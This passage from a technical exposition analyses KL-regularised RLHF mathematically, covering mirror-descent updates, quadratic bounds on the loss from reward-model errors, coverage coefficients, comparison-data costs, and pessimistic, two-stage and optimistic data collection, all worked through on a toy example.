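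The bound depends on the number of responses only through its logarithm. With a thousand responses instead of three, it rises from 23.4 to 58.8. If training starts from a language model, the bound depends instead on how often that model gives the comparator's response. For a response it gives once in a billion, K is 20.7 and the bound for a thousand rounds is about 102, still only 0.10 per round. In the worst case, no method can do much better, because exponential weights is asymptotically optimal for this problem.

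The guarantee concerns the average over the rounds, and the final policy could be worse than average. With a fixed score that cannot happen, and the bound improves as well. Huang and colleagues show that the average score rises with every exact step, and that after T steps

E_u[f] − E_{π_{T+1}}[f] ≤ KL(u‖π_1)/(αT).

The αT/8 term accounts for choosing π_t before seeing f_t, so it drops out when the score is fixed. Without it, there is no reason to keep α small. In the toy case, the bound says that ten steps of size 1 leave the average reward at most 0.161 below C's, and the true gap is 0.012. The bound is loose because with a fixed score the odds of B against C fall by a constant factor, exp(−0.4α), at every step. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves this kind of geometric convergence for sequential decisions, with any constant step size.

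### Where errors in the score enter

Suppose the learner updates with an estimate f_t + e_t that also lies between 0 and 1. The proof goes through unchanged for the estimated scores. Converting back to the true scores adds one term to the bound:

Σ_t (E_{π_t}[e_t] − E_u[e_t]).

The extra term increases when the estimate is too high for the learner's responses or too low for the comparator's. Errors on responses that neither policy gives add nothing to it. If no error exceeds ε in size, the extra term is at most 2εT. This limit grows in proportion to T, while the rest of the bound grows like √T, so the errors dominate in a long run.

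Whether they accumulate depends on their pattern. In the toy case, if the comparator always answers C, the learned rewards add 0.21 to the bound in a round where the learner still follows the reference policy. Because the learned rewards rank the responses correctly, the policy shifts towards C and this amount falls to zero. Had C's learned reward been 0.4 instead of 0.7, the policy would have settled on B and lost 0.4 in every round from then on.

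Random errors are far less harmful. The policy depends on the scores only through their sum, so independent errors partly cancel. If each of 100 estimates has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.02. *Leverage the Average* gives this averaging as the main reason for the success of KL penalties in reinforcement learning. Penalizing changes from the previous policy implicitly averages the value estimates, so the performance bound contains the average of the errors rather than their total.

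That argument requires new errors at each step. A reward model fitted once makes the same errors at every step, so averaging does not reduce them. *StaQ* (2025) points out that even when training refits the estimates, it usually reuses the same neural network and overlapping data, so successive errors are correlated. In its experiments in simple environments, the averaged error still fell below the latest single error as training went on.

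The step may also be inexact, since no one can reweight every possible response of a language model. Huang and colleagues prove that the final policy keeps nearly the same guarantee if each new policy is close enough to the exact step in KL divergence. The tolerance is strict, at about 0.00001 for ten steps in the toy case. This is a sufficient condition, and training may well succeed with larger errors.

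### Adding the pull to the reference

Plain mirror descent drifts away from π_ref without limit. To keep the original KL penalty, the step needs a second one. The next policy maximises

αE_π[f_t] − (α/η)KL(π‖π_ref) − (1 − α/η)KL(π‖π_t),

with α no larger than η. Dividing by α turns this into J(π) − (1/α − 1/η)KL(π‖π_t), so the trainer is maximising J, with an extra charge for moving away from the last policy. The two weights α/η and 1 − α/η sum to one, so the earlier result for several reference policies applies, and the penalties merge into one from a weighted geometric mean:

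π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(α/η) · π_t(y)^(1−α/η) · exp(αf_t(y)).

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use this update to train models for whole conversations. (Their α is 1/η here, and their η_t is the step size.)

The formula can be rearranged as a plain mirror-descent step with score f_t(y) − (1/η) log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)), the net score from the derivation of the softmax policy. The process stops when all the net scores are equal, which is the condition that defines π_f.

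For a fixed score the speed is exact. The softmax formula gives log π_f = log π_ref + ηf plus a constant. Taking logarithms in the update and substituting this gives

log π_{t+1} = (α/η) log π_f + (1 − α/η) log π_t + constant,

and subtracting log π_f from both sides gives

log(π_{t+1}/π_f) = (1 − α/η) log(π_t/π_f) + constant.

The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the log-odds of any two responses and their optimal value by 1 − α/η. The policy reaches the optimum in one step if α = η, while halving the gap takes about 69 steps if α is a hundredth of η.

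In the toy case with η = 2, α = 1 and the true rewards, the factor is one half.

| Steps | A | B | C | Shortfall in log-odds of C over A | Regularised suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.400 | 0.0797 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 0.700 | 0.0213 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.371 | 0.350 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.403 | 0.175 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.298 | 0.420 | 0.088 | 0.0003 |
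| Limit | 0.269 | 0.294 | 0.437 | 0 | 0 |

The suboptimality falls by a factor of about four with each update, because the KL divergence is roughly quadratic near its minimum. The policies in the table are softmax policies with inverse temperatures of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Plain mirror descent follows the same path, but its inverse temperature keeps increasing past 2.

With the learned rewards, the update converges just as quickly to the policy computed in one step from those rewards. That policy has a loss of 0.016 under the true rewards, and more steps do not reduce it.

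### What each penalty does

The penalty for leaving the reference determines where the policy ends up, and the penalty for leaving the last policy determines how fast it gets there. With a fixed score and exact steps, the second is unnecessary. Its value lies in handling scores that change or contain noise. If training starts at the reference, then after t steps

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(α Σ_s (1 − α/η)^(t−s) f_s(y)), with s running from 1 to t.

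The policy is thus a softmax of a moving average of the scores over roughly the last η/α steps, with older scores given less weight. If α is a hundredth of η, independent errors in the scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 leave an error of only about 0.014 in the average. However, the policy also responds slowly when the true score changes.

The pull toward the reference also limits drift. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the exponent never exceeds η, so the earlier limit on the likelihood ratio, a factor of exp(η), still holds at every step, however the scores change. Under plain mirror descent, the exponent can reach αT, which is 94 in the thousand-round example above.

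Lang and colleagues show that when the score depends on the policy, as it does when a model plays against itself, each step still multiplies the divergence from the target by 1 − α/η but also adds a term proportional to α². A constant step size therefore guarantees only that the policy gets near the target, so they use shrinking steps to reach it.

Some training methods keep only one of the two penalties. Huang and colleagues recommend resetting the reference to the latest policy at regular intervals, which is approximately mirror descent with no lasting penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty can then be strong within each stage, which makes the stage easy to solve, without limiting how far the policy moves in total. They tested this on a small problem with one response of reward 1, one of reward 0.8 and a hundred worthless ones. With a fixed reference, the penalty had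 to be weak (η of about 24), and gradient ascent took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. With η of about 0.8 and a reset every ten steps, it took 520 steps.

That test used exact rewards, and the aim was to maximise them. With a learned reward, resets remove the limit on how far the policy can move into regions where the reward model is unreliable, so they probably suit tasks with automatically checked answers better than tasks based on human preferences.

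In their language-model experiments, Lang and colleagues instead kept the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and dropped the one for moving away from the last policy. This made training simpler and used fewer computing resources, and they reasoned that the fixed reference already provides stability. They still expected the dropped penalty to improve performance, but left the question to later research.

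## What an error in the learned score costs: the mean-value bound

The plug-in policy is the softmax policy of the learned score. Its regularised suboptimality, or loss, is 0.016 in the toy case. The accuracy a reward model needs depends on how fast this loss grows with the error in the score.

Let r be the true score and r̂ the learned one, with softmax policies π* and π̂, and let Δ = r̂ − r be the error. In the toy case, Δ is 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. The loss grows like ηΔ² as long as η|Δ| is not large, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Older analyses bounded the loss by a multiple of |Δ|, so halving the error only halved the bound.

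### The older argument

Let Ĵ be the objective with r̂ in place of r. The penalty is the same in both objectives, so Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E_π[Δ] for every policy π. Adding and subtracting the learned objective at both policies gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] + (Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)).

The last bracket is zero or negative because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Dropping it leaves

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ].

The right side is large when the learned score is too high for the plug-in policy's responses or too low for the optimal policy's. The older argument then bounds each term by its absolute value:

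SubOpt(π̂) ≤ E_π̂|Δ| + E_π*|Δ| ≤ 2 max|Δ|.

Zhao and colleagues say this argument is carried over from ordinary bandit problems, and cite Xiong and colleagues' analysis as an example. It leads to a data requirement that grows as 1/ε².

Without a KL penalty, a linear bound is the right one. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, and learned rewards of 0.44 and 0.46. Each error is 0.06, and a policy that always gives the top-scoring response loses 0.1, close to the limit of 0.12. If the gap and the errors shrink tenfold, so does the loss, so no bound proportional to Δ² can hold for all such cases. This policy loses nothing until the errors reverse the ranking, and then it loses the whole gap. The softmax policy changes smoothly, so a small error moves it only slightly, and near the maximum of J a slight move reduces J very little.

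### Where the square disappears

The older argument loses the square only when it takes absolute values. The term it drops earlier, Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*), is the loss that π* would have if the learned score were the true one. By the identity for suboptimality, this equals (1/η) KL(π*‖π̂). The actual loss is (1/η) KL(π̂‖π*). Putting both into the decomposition gives

E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] = (1/η) [KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂)].

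Before the step that takes absolute values, the older bound equals the sum of the two KL divergences between the policies, divided by η. When the policies are close, the two divergences are nearly equal, and the bound is about twice the true loss.

The left side is the difference between the averages of the same error under two policies. This difference is small when Δ is small, and smaller still because a small Δ keeps the two policies close together. Bounding each average separately ignores this second effect.

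In the toy case, the average error is −0.028 under the plug-in policy and −0.060 under the optimal one. These differ by only 0.032, but the average absolute errors under the two policies are 0.100 and 0.114, which add up to 0.214. The next table shows the same calculation with every error halved, and again with every error doubled.

| Errors | Loss | Older bound before absolute values | Sum of mean absolute errors | Twice the largest error |
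|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.0041 | 0.0082 | 0.110 | 0.2 |
| As in the toy case | 0.0160 | 0.0324 | 0.214 | 0.4 |
| Double | 0.0592 | 0.1229 | 0.406 | 0.8 |

The loss and the first bound change by a factor of nearly four from row to row, and the last two bounds change by a factor of about two. The worst-case bound of 0.4 is 25 times the true loss, and this ratio grows as the reward model improves.

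### Proof of the sharp bound

The sharp proof works directly with the normalising constant. The highest attainable value of J is (1/η) log Z_r, where Z_r is the normalising constant for the true score. Likewise, the learned objective at π̂ is (1/η) log Z_r̂, and the true objective there is lower by E_π̂[Δ]. Subtracting,

SubOpt(π̂) = (1/η) [log Z_r − log Z_r̂ + η E_π̂[Δ]].

We can treat log Z as a function of the list of scores. Raising the score of response y increases log Z at the rate ηπ(y), so the tangent to log Z at r̂ has the value log Z_r̂ − η E_π̂[Δ] at r. The square bracket is the height of log Z above this tangent at r, which is the Bregman divergence of log Z between the true and the learned scores.

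To measure that height, move along the straight line from the true score to the learned one. Let f_t = r + tΔ, with t running from 0 to 1, let π_t be the softmax policy of f_t, and let G(t) = log Z for that score. Then

G′(t) = η E_π_t[Δ] and G″(t) = η² Var_π_t(Δ).

The second derivative is a variance for the same reason as in the proof of the regret bound. Taylor's theorem, applied from t = 1 back to t = 0, gives G(0) = G(1) − G′(1) + ½G″(s) for some s between 0 and 1. Rearranging and dividing by η,

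SubOpt(π̂) = (η/2) Var_π_s(Δ).

This equality holds for errors of any size. The only unknown is s, which determines the policy under which we take the variance. The constant ½ can't be lowered in general, because for very small errors all the policies on the segment are nearly the same.

With η = 2, the factor η/2 is 1, so the toy loss should equal a variance of Δ. The variance of Δ is 0.0165 under the optimal policy and 0.0156 under the plug-in policy. The loss is 0.0160, which lies between them and matches the variance at s of about 0.7.

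There is also a form with no unknown point:

SubOpt(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ t Var_π_t(Δ) dt.

Before absolute values are taken, the older bound is the same integral without the factor t. Since t averages one half, this accounts for the factor of about two.

If we know only that the highest and lowest errors differ by w, the variance is at most w²/4 under any policy, so the loss is at most ηw²/8. In the toy case w is 0.3 and the bound is 0.0225, which is only 40% above the true loss even though the bound makes no use of the policies.

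### The factor γ in the published lemmas

Published proofs usually differentiate the loss instead of log Z. Let L(t) be the true loss of π_t, so that L(0) = 0 and L(1) is the loss we want. Its derivative is

L′(t) = ηt Var_π_t(Δ).

The factor t is there because the score f_t has an error of only tΔ. At t = 0 the policy is optimal, so the slope is zero. The mean value theorem then gives, for some γ between 0 and 1,

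SubOpt(π̂) = ηγ Var_π_γ(Δ).

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, write out this exact form. They then simplify it twice, replacing γ by 1 and the variance by the mean square, which is never smaller:

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ η E_π_γ[Δ²].

This inequality is Lemma 3.9 of Zhao and colleagues and Lemma 2 of Wu and colleagues, who state it for any two score functions. It therefore covers win probabilities against a fixed opponent as well as rewards.

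The factor γ takes the place of the ½ in the Taylor version. If the variance is constant along the segment, γ is exactly one half, and in the toy case it is about 0.49. Replacing γ with 1 doubles the bound, and using the mean square adds another 12%, so the published lemma gives a bound of 0.036 when the actual loss is 0.016. Theorists who care only about how the loss scales with the error can ignore this constant factor.

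The statement of Zhao and colleagues' lemma also contains an equality that omits γ, although their proof includes it. In the toy case, the expression without γ is at least 0.031, about twice the true loss, for every policy on the segment. The inequality is correct, and their later results depend only on it.

The same argument applies to the average loss over many prompts, with a single value of γ for all of them. Small errors cause a loss roughly proportional to their square. If a reward model's errors are ten times as large but occur on only a tenth of the prompts, the mean absolute error is unchanged, but the average loss is about ten times as high, provided the larger errors are still in this quadratic range.

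The lemma takes the error as given, whatever caused it. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the same interpolation to a reward model trained with a privacy-preserving method, and combines the result with a separate bound on that model's error.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* reaches the square by another route. It derives the older bound before absolute values from the concavity of J, then applies the mean value theorem to the change in the policy, which is itself roughly proportional to ηΔ. The idea is sound, but its formula for that change counts only the effect of each response's own reward. The full derivative along the segment is

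dπ_t(y)/dt = η π_t(y) (Δ(y) − E_π_t[Δ]),

where the last term is the effect of the other responses' errors through Z. That effect is not negligible, since it alone accounts for the error in B's probability in the toy case. With the full derivative, this route gives η times the average variance along the segment, which is again the sum of the two divergences divided by η.

### Why constant errors cost nothing

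If the learned score is too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt, Δ is constant, so its variance and the loss are both zero. This agrees with the earlier result that such a shift doesn't change the policy.

Adding a constant to the learned reward changes the mean-square version of the bound but not the loss. In the toy case, adding 1 to all three learned rewards raises η E[Δ²] from 0.036 to 1.86, while the loss stays at 0.016. This matters for Bradley-Terry rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting a suitable constant from Δ for each prompt before squaring fixes the problem. Zhao and colleagues include such an offset in their coverage condition for preference data.

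Errors in the learned score harm the policy only if they differ between responses to the same prompt. For example, a reward model that overrates every answer to a medical question by the same amount has no effect on the policy, but one that overrates long answers relative to short ones shifts the policy towards longer answers.

### Which policy weights the errors

The variance is taken under a policy on the segment between the optimal policy and the plug-in policy, which nobody has trained. The choice of policy on that segment makes little difference to the variance when η|Δ| is small, but can change it by orders of magnitude when η|Δ| is large.

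Suppose η = 10 and the optimal policy gives a particular response once in a thousand times. If the learned reward for that response is 0.5 too low and all the others are right, the loss is only 0.0001, because the policy loses almost nothing by dropping a rare response. If the learned reward is instead 0.5 too high, the plug-in policy gives the response 13% of the time, and the loss is 0.051, about 500 times as large. The formula that uses the variance under the optimal policy gives 0.0012 in both cases. An analyst who checked the reward model only on good responses would therefore miss most of the potential loss.

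Developers can sample from the plug-in policy, so a bound that uses its variance is more convenient. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves one, which in the present notation is

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ η φ(b) Var_π̂(Δ), with φ(b) = (e^b − 1 − b)/b².

Here b is the largest value of η(E_π̂[Δ] − Δ(y)) over all responses. It measures how much the learned score undervalues the most undervalued response, relative to the score's average error. When b is near zero, φ is close to ½ and the bound is nearly exact. φ rises to 0.72 at b = 1 and 5.7 at b = 5. In the toy case, b is 0.34 and the bound is 0.0175.

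The correction for b is necessary because samples from the plug-in policy rarely include responses whose learned reward is far too low. Suppose η = 10 and the plug-in policy gives an excellent answer only once in a thousand times because its learned reward is 0.7 too low. With the right reward, the policy would give that answer more than half the time. The loss is 0.073, but η/2 times the plug-in variance is only 0.0024. Replacing the factor 1/2 with φ(b) gives a bound of 0.108, which is above the loss. But estimating b requires some knowledge of responses that the policy almost never gives.

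*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses a simpler bound, η times the mean squared error under the learned policy. In the last example this would be 0.0049, well below the loss, so the bound cannot hold for every error. A sufficient condition is that the learned score is nowhere below the true one. To see why, write the loss as

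SubOpt(π̂) = (1/η) log E_π̂[exp(−ηΔ)] + E_π̂[Δ].

When u ≥ 0, exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2. If Δ ≥ 0, setting u = ηΔ and using log(1 + v) ≤ v gives a loss of at most (η/2) E_π̂[Δ²]. Methods that add a large enough uncertainty bonus to the estimated score satisfy Δ ≥ 0. The plug-in policy has no such bonus, so it needs either the φ(b) correction or a limit on how far the policies on the segment can differ.

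### Average reward still changes linearly

The quadratic bound applies to J, which includes the penalty. The average reward alone changes in proportion to the error. In the toy case, it is 0.594 under the optimal policy and 0.520 under the plug-in policy, a drop of 0.074. The plug-in policy is closer to the reference, so its penalty is 0.058 smaller and the loss in J is 0.016. Halving the error halves the drop in average reward, to 0.037, and reduces the loss in J to a quarter.

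For small errors, the average reward changes by approximately η times the covariance between reward and error under the optimal policy. If the reward model understates the gaps between responses, as this one does, the covariance is negative and the average reward falls. If it overstates the gaps, the average reward rises, but J still falls because the policy moves further from the reference and the penalty increases by more than the reward does.

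*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* finds the same split in its guarantees. With n comparisons, its bound on the loss in J shrinks like 1/n, while its bound on the loss in average reward shrinks only like 1/√n. For a developer who cares only about reward and uses the penalty mainly to keep training stable, the 1/√n bound is the relevant guarantee.

### When the linear regime returns

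The loss can never exceed w, the range of the errors, because the older bound before absolute values is a difference between two averages of Δ. Together with the variance bound, this gives

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ min(w, ηw²/8).

The quadratic bound is smaller when ηw is below 8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, errors can span at most 2, so at η = 2 the quadratic bound is always smaller. At η = 10, which corresponds to Rafailov and colleagues' default penalty weight, it is smaller only for errors that span less than 0.8, and at η = 100 only for errors that span less than 0.08.

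An example with two responses shows the transition. Suppose the reference policy picks each response half the time, one response has a true reward 0.2 higher than the other, and the reward model scores them equally. The plug-in policy then equals the reference policy, and its loss is (1/η) log cosh(0.1η).

| η | Loss | Variance bound, ηw²/8 | Older bound before absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
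| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.025 | 0.0462 |
| 20 | 0.0663 | 0.100 | 0.0964 |
| 100 | 0.0931 | 0.500 | 0.1000 |

At η = 1, the variance bound is almost exact and the older bound is twice the loss. At η = 100, the variance bound is more than five times too large, while the older bound is only 7% too large. As η grows, the loss approaches 0.1, half the gap in reward, because in the limit the optimal policy always gives the better response and the plug-in policy gives it half the time. The loss is then proportional to the error, as it is without a penalty.

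Zhao and colleagues use such pairs to prove that no algorithm can avoid the transition. In their construction, each of many prompts has two responses whose rewards differ by a small amount c, and the learner has to find out which is better. If it fails, the loss grows like ηc² when ηc is small and like c when ηc is large. Their proof switches from the first estimate to the second once the target loss reaches 1/(64η).

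## How much data the score needs, and how to collect it

By the mean-value bound, a plug-in policy's loss is at most η times the squared error of the learned score, averaged over responses from a policy partway between the optimal one and the plug-in one. To work out how many labels are needed to keep the loss small, we need to know how fast the squared error falls as data accumulate, and how errors on the responses people have labelled relate to errors on the responses the new policy will give.

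### From squared error to sample size

Suppose a collection policy μ answers randomly chosen prompts and people rate the responses. Each rating is the true reward plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The learner has N candidate reward functions, including the true one, and uses least squares to pick the candidate with the smallest total squared distance from the ratings.

Let Δ_i be a candidate's error on the i-th response and z_i the noise in that rating. The candidate's total squared distance exceeds the true reward's by

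Σ_i Δ_i² − 2 Σ_i Δ_i z_i.

A wrong candidate can win only if the noise term outweighs the first sum. With Gaussian noise, the probability of that is at most exp(−Σ_i Δ_i²/(8σ²)). Allowing for all N candidates, the winner satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_i Δ_i² ≤ 8σ² log(N/δ).

The mean squared error is therefore of order log(N/δ)/n on the n rated responses, and also on fresh responses from μ, with a larger constant. Wang and colleagues prove a version for collection policies that change from round to round, where the total squared error over T rounds is at most 72 log(2NT³/δ). For comparisons, maximum likelihood replaces least squares, and a similar argument bounds the squared error in the win probabilities.

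The typical error falls like 1/√n in the number of labels n, so its square falls like 1/n. The loss is at most proportional to η times the squared error, so about η/ε labels, multiplied by log N and a factor for coverage, are enough to reach a loss of ε. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, this would take about 1/ε² labels.

In the toy case, suppose each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, the reference policy chooses the responses, and the learned reward is each response's average rating. For small errors, the expected loss at η = 2 is about 0.58/n after n ratings, so reducing it to 0.01 takes around 58 ratings and reducing it to 0.001 takes around 580.

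Reward models have continuous parameters, so the number of candidates is infinite, and the theory replaces N with a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate to a chosen accuracy. For a linear reward with d features, the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly like d times the logarithm of one over that accuracy. The assumption that one candidate is true matters more than the assumption that the number of candidates is finite, because without a true candidate the error stops falling at some positive level, no matter how many labels we collect.

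### Coverage

So far the argument bounds the score's error only on responses from μ. The simplest way to extend the bound to another policy π is to multiply it by the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x). If π gives no response more than five times as often as μ does, the score's mean squared error on responses from π is at most five times its error on responses from μ.

Such ratios ignore the fact that a reward model generalises. A second kind of coefficient measures how far two candidates can disagree on one response, given how closely they agree on average over the data:

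D²(x, y) = max (R′(x, y) − R(x, y))² / E_μ[(R′ − R)²],

where the maximum is over pairs of candidates. For a linear reward θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a list of d features, let Σ = E_μ[φφᵀ]. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives D²(x, y) ≤ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ.

As an example, suppose the reward is a linear function of a response's length ℓ, so that the features are 1 and ℓ. If lengths in the data have mean m and standard deviation s, then

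φᵀΣ⁻¹φ = 1 + (ℓ − m)²/s².

For a response four standard deviations longer than average, this is 17, so the squared error there is at most 17 times the average. This bound holds only if the reward is linear in length, but it applies even when the data contain no response that long and the ratio of probabilities is therefore infinite.

The average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over the data equals d, so the maximum is at least d. Zhao and colleagues (2024) note that a well-designed collection policy can keep the maximum at order d. Comparison data reveal only differences in reward, so Zhao and colleagues' condition for such data subtracts each feature's average for the prompt. In the length example, this removes the 1 and leaves 16.

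The table lists several coverage coefficients from the literature. Its values are for the toy case when the reference policy collects the data and each response has its own reward parameter, so D²(y) = 1/π_ref(y).

| Coefficient | Definition | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy coverage, D² | Largest D²(x, y) over all responses | 5 |
| Single-policy coverage | Average of D²(x, y) over the optimal policy's responses | 3.7 |
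| Global ratio | Largest π/π_ref over all policies and responses | 5 |
| Optimal-policy ratio, C* | Largest π*/π_ref over all responses | 2.2 |

For a language model, the global ratio is one over the probability of the rarest response, which is too large to be useful. A common refinement is to consider only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, but that may not help much. Suppose the reference gives a response one time in a billion. A policy that gives it a fifth of the time and otherwise follows the reference has a KL divergence of only about 3.6, yet the ratio for that response is 200 million. The softmax form restricts the policy much more, since it limits the ratio to exp(η) when scores lie between 0 and 1.

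The number of labels required also grows faster under the older, linear analysis as coverage worsens. With a coverage ratio C, that analysis bounds the loss by a multiple of C/√n and so requires about C²/ε² labels. The quadratic analysis requires about Cη/ε.

### The price of comparisons

With Bradley-Terry labels, the data determine win probabilities, which the learner has to convert into reward differences. This is hard when one response is much better than the other, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. A true difference of 5 gives a win probability of 99.3%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%.

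The variance of an estimated difference t after n comparisons of the same pair is about

(2 + e^t + e^(−t))/n.

The numerator is 4 at t = 0, about 5 at t = 1, 150 at t = 5 and 22,000 at t = 10. So if rewards range from 0 to B, the worst case grows like e^B. Zhao and colleagues' sample sizes for comparisons include this factor, which they note is common in the field. e^B is also the odds that a judge prefers the best possible response to the worst, so if the judge does so 99% of the time, the factor is about 99.

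Rescaling the rewards doesn't remove this factor, because the judge's consistency fixes their scale, but choosing better pairs can reduce it. Suppose we want to find out which of two responses, with rewards 5 and 6, is better. If we compare them directly, we need about 20 comparisons for the difference in reward to equal two standard errors. If we instead compare each with a poor response of reward 0, we need about 4,400 comparisons in total for the same precision.

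*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this observation. Many online methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. As training improves the current policy, its response wins almost every time and the labels become uninformative. The paper's method instead draws the second response from a recent version of the trained policy, which it periodically updates, and adds an exploration bonus for possible wins over that version. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with the reward range instead of exponentially. The guarantee is for average reward without the KL penalty, so it does not automatically combine with the η/ε rate.

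### Fixed data: plug-in policies and pessimism

Often the developer has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Wu and colleagues prove that the plug-in policy is within ε of the best value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of comparisons is at least

6η e^(2η+1) C log(N/δ)/ε.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 here. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, and it equals 1 when both responses in every data pair come from that policy. The next table assumes 1,000 candidate rewards, C = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

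| η | Comparisons required by the bound | Same expression without e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁴ |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁴ |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁴ |
| 10 | 7.8 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁵ |

The required number of comparisons is large but feasible at η = 1, but at η = 10 it is about 78 trillion. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at η = 10, despite its fast rate in ε.

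The exponential comes from using the bound on the likelihood ratio to move from the reference to the in-between policy. It can be reduced to a single factor of e^η, because the loss is at most η times the variance of the error under the in-between policy, and that variance is at most e^η times the variance under the reference. This lowers the requirement at η = 10 to about 3.6 billion. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* also lists the bound with e^η.

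However, plug-in policies cannot avoid some exponential dependence on η. Suppose η = 10, the reference gives one response once in 22,000 times, and every other response has reward 0. With a few hundred ratings, it is very likely that no one has rated the rare response, so rewards of 0 and 1 for it fit the data equally well. If its true reward is 0 and the learner picks 1, the plug-in policy gives it half the time and loses 0.43. Ruling out this error takes on the order of e^η ratings. If the true reward is 1 and the learner picks 0, the policy stays at the reference and loses only 0.07.

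When the data leave the score uncertain, the lower estimate is therefore safer. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the learned score before computing the softmax policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, use a penalty proportional to D(x, y), the square root of the coefficient above, in their KL-PCB algorithm. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, the adjusted score does not exceed the true score for any x and y.

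That one-sidedness determines which policy's responses matter. As the in-between policy moves from the optimal policy towards the learned one, the mean of Δ² changes at the rate η Cov(Δ², Δ), where the covariance is under the in-between policy. When every Δ is zero or negative, a larger Δ means a smaller Δ², so the covariance is at most zero. The mean is then greatest at the start of the path:

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ η E_π*[Δ²].

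With pessimism, the data only have to cover the optimal policy. The required sample size is of order η/ε times the single-policy coefficient times log N, with no separate factor of e^η. In the example, pessimism saves samples when the rare response is bad. If that response is excellent, single-policy coverage is poor, and finding it still takes many samples, even with pessimism.

Pessimism can make the policy worse when the data are already good enough. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* studies a version with a separate average for each response and an allowance of √(4 log(2SA/δ)/k), where S is the number of prompts, A the number of responses and k the response's number of ratings. In the toy case, suppose responses A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 ratings, and their averages equal the true rewards. With δ = 0.05, the allowances are 0.62,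 0.80 and 0.98. The plug-in policy loses nothing, but the pessimistic policy loses 0.023 because it discounts C, the best response, most heavily.

The allowance has no simple formula for a neural network either. Wu and colleagues give this as the main practical argument for plug-in policies, because pessimistic methods often have to solve a difficult optimisation problem over all plausible reward functions.

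### Collecting data in two stages

A developer who can collect new labels even once has a cheaper option than covering everything with the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes the following procedure:

1. Collect m ratings of the reference policy's responses and fit a reward.
2. Compute the plug-in policy from it, and collect n ratings of that policy's responses.
3. Refit the reward on all the data and compute the final plug-in policy.

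The first stage only has to make the reward accurate to within 1/η on every response, regardless of ε, which takes m of order η²D² log N. Once the first and final rewards both reach this accuracy, the intermediate policy and every policy on the path from the optimal to the final one have scores within 2/η of each other. The probabilities that two such softmax policies give any response differ by a factor of at most e⁴. The second-stage data therefore cover every policy on the path, and n of order (η/ε) log N is enough.

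Coverage therefore contributes a separate term instead of multiplying η/ε. Apart from logarithms and constants, the total number of labels is η²D² + η/ε, compared with D²η/ε for a single stage. With η = 10, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 20,000 instead of 1,000,000. The constants reduce this advantage, since the second term has a factor of e⁴, about 55. The second stage helps only when ε is well below 1/η, because otherwise the first stage alone needs as many labels as the one-stage method.

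The same scheme works for comparisons, with the sample sizes of both stages multiplied by e^B. It remains an open question whether the data requirement can depend additively on coverage when the theory assumes only a bounded probability ratio. The scheme suits human labelling because the model stays fixed while people label, whereas fully online methods update it after every label.

### Learning online: bonuses and greedy sampling

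In online learning, the current policy generates the responses that are labeled next, so it must produce good responses now while varying them enough to keep learning. The standard approach is optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the learned score. An uncertain response then either proves to be good or receives enough labels to lose its bonus.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines this with the softmax policy in the KL-UCB algorithm. In each round, the algorithm fits the reward by least squares, adds the bonus and samples from the resulting softmax policy. With high probability, the score with the bonus is at least the true score everywhere, so its mean squared error under the learned policy bounds the loss. That policy also collects the next round's data, so no assumption about the reference policy's coverage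 is needed.

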